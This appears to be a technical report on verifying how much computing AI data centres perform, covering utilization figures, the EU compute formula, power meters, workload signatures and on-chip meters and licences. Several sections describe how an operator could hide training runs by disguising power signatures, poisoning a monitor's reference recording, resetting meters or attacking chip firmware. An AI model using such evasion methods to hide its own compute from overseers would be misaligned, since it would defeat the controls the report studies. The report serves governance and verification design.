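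Nvidia's averages are well below the 35% to 50% that its engineers consider healthy for training. Jobs also varied widely around the 25% average. The 49 jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, while the nine on 5,888 GPUs averaged 14%. MFU tends to fall as jobs grow because the chips spend more time exchanging data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts that loss at 10% to 15% on 64 GPUs for one common method. Splitting a model's layers into four stages that work like an assembly line wastes another 15% to 25%. The later stages sit idle at the start, until the first data reaches them, and again at the end, because the backward pass runs in the opposite direction and finishes at the earlier stages. Scattering a job at random across the servers of a 512-GPU cluster can also make it two to three times slower.

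Heat and power use also limit a chip's speed. The H100's data sheet peak assumes that its tensor cores run at 1,830 million cycles per second. When Nvidia's engineers had an H100 multiply large 16-bit matrices continuously, the chip kept slowing down to stay within its power and temperature limits, and averaged 1,352 million cycles per second. At that speed, it could reach at most 74% of its listed peak, however efficient the program.

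An MFU figure, like a total in H100-equivalents, needs a stated number format, since 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak is only 20% of its 8-bit peak. During the run on 6,144 GB200s, the developers at times switched from a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers to 16-bit numbers only. The chips performed about as many operations per second as before, but the reported MFU rose because it was now measured against the lower 16-bit peak.

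### The European Commission's formula

Developers who want to know whether a model falls under the European Union's rules have to turn these quantities into a number of operations. The guidelines on general-purpose AI models that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025 offer a formula based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the average utilization over that time. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With the 16-bit peak and an assumed utilization of 50%, the result is:

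370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

If U were 25%, the average across Nvidia's 608 jobs, the answer would be half as large. That difference is well outside the 30% error the guidelines allow, so a developer needs a measured value of U.

The alternative is to leave the hardware out and multiply 6 by the number of weights and the number of training tokens. This gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The method needs no utilization figure, but it ignores the operations that compare tokens with one another, which grow with the length of the texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a fuller formula that includes them. By that formula, a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 15% more operations than the short formula gives if the texts are 8,192 tokens long, and about three and a half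 times as many if they are 131,072 tokens long.

According to the guidelines, the short formula suits models that have far more weights than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. A 70-billion-weight model passes that test with any realistic text, so the test doesn't identify texts that are too long for the formula. Comparing the text length with the model's width would work better.

Developers may leave out the recomputation of intermediate results. The guidelines do not specify whether U means MFU or HFU, but only MFU fits this exclusion. A developer who used HFU for a model with full recomputation would report 8 operations for every 6 that count. The excess is 25% of the reported figure, within the permitted error.

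For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning. This includes the computing used to generate unpublished training texts with another model, even texts the developer discarded. Operations count equally at every precision, whereas TPP would give a 4-bit multiplication a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one.

A developer need not count safety tests, failed experiments, the training of reward models (which score another model's answers), or the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learned from. An honest developer's declared total can therefore be far below the number of operations its chips performed for the project.

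### Which shares can a verifier check?

Multiplying figures from different fleets gives a rough estimate of how much installed capacity does useful work. If 80% of the chips have power, 99% of those work, the working chips are assigned to jobs 93% of the time, and training reaches 39% of the 16-bit peak, a fleet of H100s delivers 29% of its capacity. Using Alibaba's earlier figure of 68% for time assigned to jobs and Nvidia's 20% for training, it delivers 11%. The same output is 14% and 5% of the 8-bit peak, which is the basis for H100-equivalents.

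Almost all of these inputs come from the operators. Alibaba's staff measured much of what the public knows about Alibaba's fleet, and Nvidia's staff did the same for Nvidia's. Because Alibaba published its raw records, researchers elsewhere could identify the jobs that never start, which the 93% allocation figure does not reflect.

Operators' figures can also be badly wrong without any intent to deceive. One Nvidia job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet. The chips' counters (the basis for most proposals for on-chip metering) showed 26%. The model shrank its data before passing it to most of its layers, but the training software counted operations as if it had not. With the correct count, the MFU was 18%.

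The number of active chip-hours is easier to check from outside. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the units that power each server, with seals and cameras against tampering. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so a verifier could compare the meter readings with invoices. But the meters would have to distinguish working chips from idle ones. In one job that Lei and colleagues recorded, an Nvidia L40S drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and 110 watts with a program that was loaded but inactive.

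The share of peak performance that the chips achieve is the hardest figure to check, and a prover under a limit on use gains by understating it. Suppose meters show that 100,000 H100s were active for 70% of a 30-day month. At their 16-bit peak, they would have performed 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The operator declares an MFU of 20%, which gives 3.6 × 10^25. But Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach around 50%, which would give 9.0 × 10^25. The difference is enough to train five more models at the European threshold, and the meter readings alone cannot rule out that much undeclared computation.

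## What can measurements outside the chip show about use?

Compute accounting can catch operators who hide work by understating their MFU. It compares the computing that a site did, or could have done while its chips were active, with the computing that its declared work needed. If the declared work explains nearly all of the first amount, too little remains for a large hidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry of chip activity that inspectors check, followed by a demonstration that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

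Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chip, where the prover's software cannot alter the readings. All three need another check, such as re-running samples of the work, to confirm that the prover did what it declared.

| Option | Total to explain | Part that declared work explains | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: efficient execution | Active chip-hours | Declared operations / (peak operations per hour × MFU) | The declared work ran about as efficiently as possible | Nobody knows the best possible MFU exactly, and honest operators often fall short of it |
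| B: operations from energy | Operations estimated from power draw | Declared operations × HFU / MFU | The verifier knows how many operations a joule pays for | The prover controls most of what changes that number |
| C: physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose readings match a checked workload | Other work cannot imitate the signature | A signature identifies a kind of work, not an amount |

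### Option A: chip-hours and assumed efficiency

Option A needs the least new technology, since Baker and colleagues think that counting chip-hours requires no major research. Suppose meters show that 10,000 H100s were active for 90 days:

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours

The prover declares one training run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100's 16-bit peak is 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.56 × 10^18 per hour. If the verifier assumes an MFU of 40%, the declared run explains:

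2.5 × 10^25 / (3.56 × 10^18 × 0.4) = 17.6 million chip-hours

That is 81% of the total. In the other 4.0 million chip-hours, the same chips at the same MFU could have performed another 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The result depends heavily on the assumed MFU.

| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained | Share of total | FLOP that could be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 21.6 million | 100% | 0 |
| 40% | 17.6 million | 81% | 5.8 × 10^24 |
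| 45.5% | 15.4 million | 71% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 14.0 million | 65% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Each percentage point of MFU adds 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP to the possible gap. Above 45.5% MFU, the gap is large enough to train a secret model at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A cautious verifier has to assume a high MFU, even though this makes the prover look worse. If it assumed a low one, a prover whose code ran faster than expected could finish the declared work early and use the remaining hours for hidden work. The prover could also run the hidden work in a faster number format. At 8 bits and the same 40% utilization, the 4.0 million spare chip-hours would yield 1.2 × 10^25 operations instead of 5.8 × 10^24.

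Assuming a high MFU can cause false alarms. Suppose an honest operator trains only the declared model, at an MFU of 32.5%, which is above the 25% average of Nvidia's 608 training jobs. A verifier who assumes 50% will still find 35% of the chip-hours, or 7.6 million, unexplained. A dishonest operator could train the same model at 50% and use those 7.6 million chip-hours to train a secret one. Both operators would submit the same declaration, and the meters would count the same number of chip-hours.

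Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best MFU that developers have achieved on similar work and similar clusters, instead of a large overestimate. The verifier could also help inefficient operators reach that level, perhaps for a fee, since better code would save them money. This help would transfer technology to a rival, though the possible efficiency gains are limited. Some operators have good reasons to be inefficient. For example, a company that promises quick replies may run small batches that leave much of each chip idle. The verifier could confirm from the users' side that replies are fast.

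A small unexplained share can still be a lot of computing in a large fleet. If a million H100s run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, one percent of a year's operations is enough to train 12 models at the European threshold. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of unexplained operations as well as their share.

### Option B: operations from energy

Option B avoids the assumption about efficiency by estimating how many operations the chips really executed. Every operation uses some energy, so the verifier multiplies the power draw by the number of operations per unit of energy and adds up the results over time:

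operations = ∫ P(t) × e(M(t)) dt, from the start to the end of the period

P is the power in watts (joules per second), and e is the number of operations per joule. M is what the verifier measures to work out e, such as temperature, active hours, the type of cooling and the wear on the chip. For example, a chip that draws a steady 500 watts for an hour uses 1.8 million joules, so at 500 billion operations per joule it performs 9 × 10^17 operations. If the true ratio were a trillion operations per joule, the chip would have performed twice as many operations with the same power reading.

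Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the ratio varies on Nvidia A100s. They report its inverse, the energy per operation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). In their physical model, this energy is proportional to the amount of circuitry that switches and to the square of the voltage. They multiplied matrices in every combination of five number formats, six patterns of values and two ways of fetching the data. The most efficient combination used 0.786 picojoules per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much.

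Number format had by far the largest effect on energy use. Computing with 32-bit floating-point numbers used 13.5 times as much energy as computing with 8-bit integers, because wider numbers require more circuitry to switch. The values themselves changed the energy by a factor of 1.88, because a circuit uses energy when its bits flip and multiplying zeros flips few of them.

Memory traffic added only 4% in these tests, because the chip used each number many times after fetching it. This traffic matters much more in memory-limited work, such as generating text for a few users. Fetching a number from the memory chips beside the processor takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the processor.

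Operations per second rise in proportion to a chip's clock speed, but power rises faster because a faster clock generally needs a higher voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machines, so they assumed, based on the normal range of voltages, that clock speed can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5.

Hot transistors leak more current, which uses energy without performing operations, and a chip that gets too hot slows its clock. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

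Baker and colleagues think a verifier could model all this with small errors for any given workload, but the workload is what the verifier is trying to check. The model may therefore give several possible answers, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving users. In a simplified example, the first of two servers could have done 100 operations of job X or 200 of job Y, and the second could have done 200 of X or 100 of Y. The prover claims 100 of X on the first server and 100 of Y on the second, but actually swaps the jobs, does 200 of each, and keeps half the results secret. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would accept only declarations that assign jobs to servers efficiently.

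Chips also use energy on repeated operations, which the declared total leaves out. If the developer recomputes all intermediate results, a declared run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 3.3 × 10^25 on the hardware. A verifier who allows no recomputation will be unable to account for 8.3 × 10^24 of those operations. But if the verifier allows full recomputation, a prover who avoids it could hide the same number of undeclared operations. The agreement could instead cap the ratio of HFU to MFU, but a strict cap would make training less efficient. Option B suits inference better, since HFU and MFU are normally equal there.

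### How accurate are estimates from power?

Two small experiments in 2026 tried to recover the number of training operations from power. Both used the same basic method:

operations = (energy above idle − other overheads) / energy per operation

The researcher estimated the overheads and the energy per operation from training jobs of known size, then tested the formula on other jobs. The jobs trained small language models of different widths and depths on random text, using different batch sizes.

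| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia development board | Two linked Nvidia V100s, an older data centre chip |
| Training jobs | 21, at 32 bits | 88, at 16 bits |
| Inputs | Power and memory activity | Power, memory activity and traffic between the chips |
| Error on new jobs | 4.5% on average | 15.1% median; 12.9% with power alone; 10.4% with a small neural network |

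On the V100s, the simple formula became more accurate when it ignored memory activity and traffic between the chips. If that held for larger systems, a verifier could use ordinary power meters instead of more intrusive sensors. An error of 10.4% on the declared run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the gap that option A leaves at an MFU of 40%.

The errors would probably be much larger in a real inspection. Each experiment used only one number format, which removed the largest source of variation that Kimpson and colleagues found. The readings came from sensors built into the boards, and the jobs kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher also tried to fool the V100 estimator. Unusually large batches worked best, and the strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% too low. The neural network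 was the most accurate method on ordinary jobs and the easiest to fool. Three six-second pauses made the monitoring program record one training run as four jobs, which would matter if a rule applied to each run separately.

Measurements of larger machines show why it is difficult to infer the amount of computation from power. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, predicted the power of servers with eight H100s from the operations in each training step. Their average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for estimates based on the server's rated power. But power levels off as the work gets heavier. One job performed 64 times as many operations per server in each step as another, but its servers drew only 1.6% more power. A small error in power can therefore become a huge error in the estimated number of operations per step. The jobs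 may have differed by less or more than 64 times in operations per second, because steps can differ in length.

### How much work could a power reading hide?

A prover who wants to cheat will choose the conditions that make the estimate least accurate. Kimpson and colleagues calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that a perfect power meter could miss. They assumed a verifier who had confirmed the declared work and its number format but did not know the values in the calculations, the clock speed or the chip's idle power.

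Their calculation can be illustrated with a single A100 whose declared work uses 42% of its 16-bit peak, or 131 trillion operations per second. Each 16-bit operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending on the values and how the chip fetches them, so the declared work could draw between 144 and 287 watts. The verifier has to accept a draw of 287 watts, so a prover who runs the work at 144 watts could use the other 143 for undeclared work. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 41 watts, which brings the power available for undeclared work to 184 watts.

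The hidden operations that use the least energy are 8-bit multiplications of zeros, at 0.51 picojoules each. The spare 184 watts could therefore power about 361 trillion of them per second, 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. There is also enough time to run them, because the declared work leaves the chip free 58% of the time and its 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. At any other level of declared work, either the spare energy or the spare time would allow fewer hidden operations.

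The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that perhaps no single program can reach. Multiplying zeros also produces nothing useful. In a test, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden 8-bit work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the limit for this kind of verifier lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The limit would fall to 0.34 if the verifier could observe the chips' clock speed and re-run the declared work to measure its energy. This assumes that the verifier's chips use nearly the same energy per operation as the prover's. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%, but nobody has measured the difference across other models and cooling systems. If the verifier re-ran the work without knowing the clock speed, the limit would stay near 1. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock speed, but no such method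 is ready for use.

The limit falls to 0.071 if the hidden work consists of real language-model calculations like the two the team measured, which took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. Ruling out the idle power of a cold chip lowers it to 0.059. If these fractions applied to the 10,000 H100s, the worst case over 90 days would be 2.6 × 10^25 hidden operations at 0.34 and 4.5 × 10^24 at 0.059. At an MFU of 40%, option B would then be better than option A only if nearly every condition held. The true figures for a data centre could be higher, because the researchers read the energy from a counter on the chip and have no version of the calculation for many chips sharing power and cooling.

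### Option C: physical signatures

The pattern of a chip's power draw over time can also identify the kind of work it is doing. For option C, the verifier records the expected power pattern of each declared workload and counts the chip-hours that match. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work from power alone would probably be difficult against a determined state. Recent experiments on single chips are more encouraging.

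For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's weights, because this step is quieter than the rest.

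They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The classifier was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, and it caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. It caught the hardest disguise, training a small add-on to the model in short bursts between stretches of inference, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power at each update raised this to at least 98%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a similar study using the chips' own sensors. Accuracy was about 98% overall and 43% on the hardest disguise, but an operator could falsify the sensor readings.

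A classifier like this has to learn from examples of cheating, so it may miss new methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead trained a model only on permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The permitted work, on one H200, was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

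This method depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A dishonest reference is more dangerous. The last part of the recording, which contained 340 windows (about 28 minutes), sets how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to that part made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing any false alarms that would reveal the problem. The monitor still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training would not have exposed the sabotage. The verifier would therefore need to control what the chip runs during the recording.

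Neither method measures how much work the chip did. Both models use only the shape of the signal, not its strength, and the probes respond only to changes in current, so their recordings cannot supply the average power that option B needs. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might find a way to compress a workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature. The prover could then falsely declare that the work took up the saved hours too. The experiments did not test this. They also focused mainly on hidden training, so they do not show whether a signature could expose one inference job hidden inside another.

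### From one chip to a data centre

The number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of chips. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. A single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean about 270 a day. Inspectors would need an automatic way to dismiss most of them without also dismissing real violations.

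Meters for a whole building are cheaper than meters for each chip, and a few standard ones may be enough, but they also measure everything else in the building. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s and their servers use about 16 kilowatts and that cooling adds between 30% and 110%, for a total of 21 to 34 kilowatts. The uncertainty about cooling alone, about 13 kilowatts, is larger than the chips' combined rated power of 11 kilowatts. Measuring each chip separately avoids this problem but may require a new component between every chip and its power supply.

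A meter on each server is a compromise that works fairly well for counting chip-hours. Newkirk and colleagues report that a server with eight H100s drew 1.8 kilowatts when idle and averaged 7.8 kilowatts during the heaviest job, so a meter can easily distinguish an idle server from a busy one. Intermediate readings are ambiguous. One job that spent much of its time waiting for data averaged 4.6 kilowatts, about what the server would draw with four chips working hard and four idle. The safe choice is to count all eight as active, but an honest operator then again has more chip-hours to explain.

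A building's power meter could still reveal large training runs by their rhythm. In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using only two meter readings a second.

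Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In tests with small models, training with this disguise also took 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. If that held for large models, the 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP that option A could leave unexplained would produce a model no better than ordinary training with 3.7 to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Combining the two options could therefore reduce the value of cheating even if some hours remained unexplained. However, the power data came entirely from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

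Any of these meters also needs protection against cheating. Inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the readings with the heat that the cooling system removes. Measurements should be frequent or at random times, so that the prover cannot slow the chips down just before each one.

### Comparison with other kinds of accounting

A verifier could try to track other resources that AI development needs. Baker and colleagues compare six of them by how few other uses they have and how much space they take up. Inspectors don't have to examine unrelated activities if a resource has few other uses, and bulky resources are harder to hide.

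| Resource | Specialized for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Computing on AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Water | No | Varies |

Computing is the only candidate that does well on both criteria. Algorithms are nearly as specialized, but someone can carry them out of the building on a memory stick. Water use depends too much on the type of cooling, since evaporative systems use roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres an hour per megawatt and other systems need none.

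Baker and colleagues borrow part of their framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses material accounting to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors read their monitoring devices on site under the facility owner's supervision, which would also suit power meters in a data centre. When the agency's findings are unclear, it often measures the whole stock of material again. Inspectors can also recount chips, but a recount would not show how many hours the chips worked last month. If the meters fail, the verifier has to assume that the chips were busy. At an MFU of 50%, 10,000 H100s could reach the European threshold during a 24-day gap in the records.

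Electricity accounting has a longer record of exposing hidden consumption. The power flowing into a section of the grid should match what its customers use, apart from small losses, so a larger gap points to theft or a broken meter. Parshall describes how the Canadian utility BC Hydro made this comparison across about 9,000 devices to find illegal cannabis farms, and cut power theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm used about as much power as a cluster of 16 H100s. The same method could help find undeclared clusters, although not directly if they sit behind a large factory's meter. It would miss clusters that generate their own power. Inside a declared data centre, comparing the main meter with the server meters could show whether someone had diverted power to unlisted machines.

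## What would on-chip metering have to add?

Sensors outside a chip leave a wide margin for hidden operations, mainly because energy per operation varies so much. Circuits inside the chip could count operations directly, and to some extent they already do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a report by the think tank RAND that lists the performance counters on Nvidia's H100. They cover floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink (which joins GPUs directly) and PCIe (which joins a GPU to the rest of its server). Engineers use such counters to find slow programs and faulty parts.

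A count of activity still has to be converted into a count of operations. Suppose a counter shows that all 132 cores of an H100 kept their tensor cores busy for 10^12 clock cycles, or about nine minutes. At 4,096 operations per core per cycle, the chip performed 5.4 × 10^17 operations on 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it would have performed twice as many, so the record has to include the number format.

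### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already collects readings like these from some customers through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data centre chips. The customer installs a small program on each server. The program gathers data on power, temperature, utilization, memory bandwidth, links and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia has published the program's source code and says the program cannot change a server's settings.

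The service also checks each GPU's integrity, daily or on request. The GPU measures its own firmware (the built-in software that controls its basic functions) and configuration, and signs the measurements with a key stored on the chip. A second Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The integrity check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but cannot run this check on it. Nvidia describes how the GPU signs the configuration measurements, but does not describe any signing of the activity readings.

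Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional when first announced. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, so the requirement targets smuggling, not how anyone uses the chips. The passage on Fleet Intelligence gives no starting date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a related condition, under which cloud providers in the region reportedly must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

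Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 GPUs so far, between 1% and 2% of the roughly 7 million H100s, H200s and Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had sold by late 2025.

A neocloud that wants to keep buying chips has good reason to send honest readings, but a government hiding a training run does not. The government would also control the servers on which the agent runs, so it could switch the agent off and report a fault, or run a modified version that halves every utilization figure. The signed integrity check would still pass, because the GPU's firmware would be genuine and the modified agent would falsify the figures later, on the server. The counters are not much safer. Ansari points out that software can reach them through firmware interfaces, and that their designers meant them for debugging.

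### Requirements for a treaty-grade meter

A trustworthy meter would replace the assumed MFU in compute accounting with a count of the operations performed. The owner of the 10,000 H100s that ran for 90 days declared one training run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At an assumed MFU of 40%, the chips could have performed another 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that the owner did not declare. If their meters showed a total of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only 10^24 would be unexplained. But the owner would then benefit from a low reading, so the meter would have to resist attempts to make it undercount.

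Clock cycles are the simplest unit, because every AI chip can count them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses them for that reason and gives the example of a permit for 10^15 cycles, which would last an H100 about six days. But cycles, like chip-hours, do not measure how many operations the chip performed. A limit on training needs a count of operations, preferably with a separate total for each number format. The verifier could then weight all formats equally, as the European Commission does, or by bit length, as TPP does, without needing a new meter. The treaty would also have to specify whether skipped multiplications by zero count. Because a meter would include padding and recomputed results, its total would normally be somewhat higher than the developer's own figure.

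The owner could also try to reset the meter to an earlier total. If the running total is in ordinary memory, the owner can save a copy on the first of the month and restore it on the thirtieth. A signature does not prevent this, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie's solution to a similar problem is eFuses, tiny elements on the chip that change state once and cannot change back. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If 100 fuses had to last five years, the chip could use one every 18 days. In that time, 10,000 H100s can perform up to 1.5 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, so an owner who could erase everything since the last fuse could hide a model above the European threshold. The chip can prevent this by burning a fuse before it starts each block of work, so that after a restart the meter still counts the whole block, including any work the chip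 had not done.

The verifier also has to know which chip produced each report and when. The chip could sign its total along with a random number the verifier has just sent, so the owner cannot submit an old report. A location check uses the same kind of exchange, so one message could serve both purposes. Clock cycles stop when the power is off, so tracking time also requires either a battery-backed clock or a verifier who records when each report arrives.

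Some reports will go missing, but this matters less if the meter keeps a lifetime total, because the next report includes whatever the chip did in the meantime. A chip that never reports again is a bigger problem, because until an inspector sees its remains, the verifier has to assume that it is running at full speed somewhere. At full speed, 1,000 missing H100s would perform 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations a month.

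The lifetime operation counts of individual chips can be added to give a site's total, because each operation happens on only one chip. It is much harder to establish how many operations went into one model, because chips pass intermediate results back and forth.

Finally, the meter should disclose no more than the agreement needs. A monthly total shows roughly how heavily a company uses its chips, but a total for every second would show the timing of its training steps, and records of memory and network traffic might reveal the structure of its models. The treaty should therefore fix the length, content and frequency of reports.

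### Adapted counters

The cheapest design keeps the existing circuits and changes the firmware. In Petrie's version, called offline licensing, the chip first checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then looks for a licence, a small file from a regulator with the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip accepts the licence only if the regulator's signature is genuine, the identity matches its own and the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used. It stores the serial number permanently, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with every cycle, and at zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

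*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which a national regulator or a treaty body would set budgets in FLOP.

Under either scheme, the regulator does not have to read the meter, because it knows how much computing it has licensed and the chips cannot have done more than that. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so an owner cannot gain extra computing by restarting it. However, an owner could stockpile licences and use them after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after receiving signed evidence that a chip has used its old ones.

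The whole scheme depends on the firmware. An attacker with physical access can load a modified version and disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the signature, which can make the chip accept that version. A flaw in any signed version is also dangerous, because chips that have not been updated can keep running that version. Attackers may also be able to interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals. Comparing several clocks on the same chip would make that harder, if a mismatch cancels the remaining allowance. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the three designs against an adversary and would use them for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate.

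### Security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the licence check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each one controls something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authorizer, for example a regulator or a group of governments.
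3. The authorizer signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

Each licence works for only one random number, so the owner cannot reuse it. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it off the chip. To unlock the chip, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. The circuits of leading AI chips are also too fine for the most common circuit-editing tools.

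The blocks take up little space. Each has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight for a block that also has to resist voltage attacks and hide its power use, because similar defences take up a lot of space on payment cards. The number of licences could also be a burden. Petrie assumes two per block per day, which comes to 2 billion a day for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. Software could handle most of this, but the authorizer would have to keep its signing keys in constant use.

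The design is incomplete as a meter. Each block counts whatever passes through it, so a block that routes data counts packets rather than multiplications. Because the number of multiplications per packet depends on the program, the allowance has no fixed equivalent in FLOP. This hardly matters for Petrie's main aim of disabling stolen or unauthorized chips. Petrie mentions a signed log of what each block has let through, but only as a possible extension.

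### A guarantee processor in an enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), that moves the checking out of the AI chip's own circuits. A small separate computer, the guarantee processor, monitors the chip, and a secure enclosure protects both.

In the more robust version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the enclosure pass through a component called an interlock. The guarantee processor reads this traffic and can compare it with the chip's memory, performance counters and power use. It can also repeat a random sample of the calculations to test whether the chip followed its instructions. It then signs a statement, such as the total number of operations, without releasing the underlying data from the enclosure.

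This design requires more hardware than the others. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 cores on a Blackwell chip. The interlock also has to encrypt data traveling between enclosures so that nobody can read or alter it. They roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and any opening for air or liquid could give an attacker a way in.

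Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show that someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which destroy the chip or its keys when sensors detect an intrusion. The first kind could rely on seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use, and the second could, for example, discharge a capacitor into the circuits. They think tamper-evident enclosures are enough for checking past use, as long as nobody could open many of them undetected. This helps a metering agreement, because they also think states can probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today.

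### Counting the operations behind one model

A developer might claim that 20% of a site is training a model and 80% is serving users, when the whole site is training the model. The developer would then be reporting the site's total computation correctly but only a fifth of the computation used to train the model. Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could prevent this by attaching a record of past work to the data that chips exchange.

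Each chip first restarts to clear its memory, and its interlock creates a new session with a count of zero. The interlock keeps a log with one entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Whenever the chip sends data, the whole log is sent too. The receiving interlock adds entries for any chips missing from its own log. For chips already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts, which is the more recent because counts only go up.

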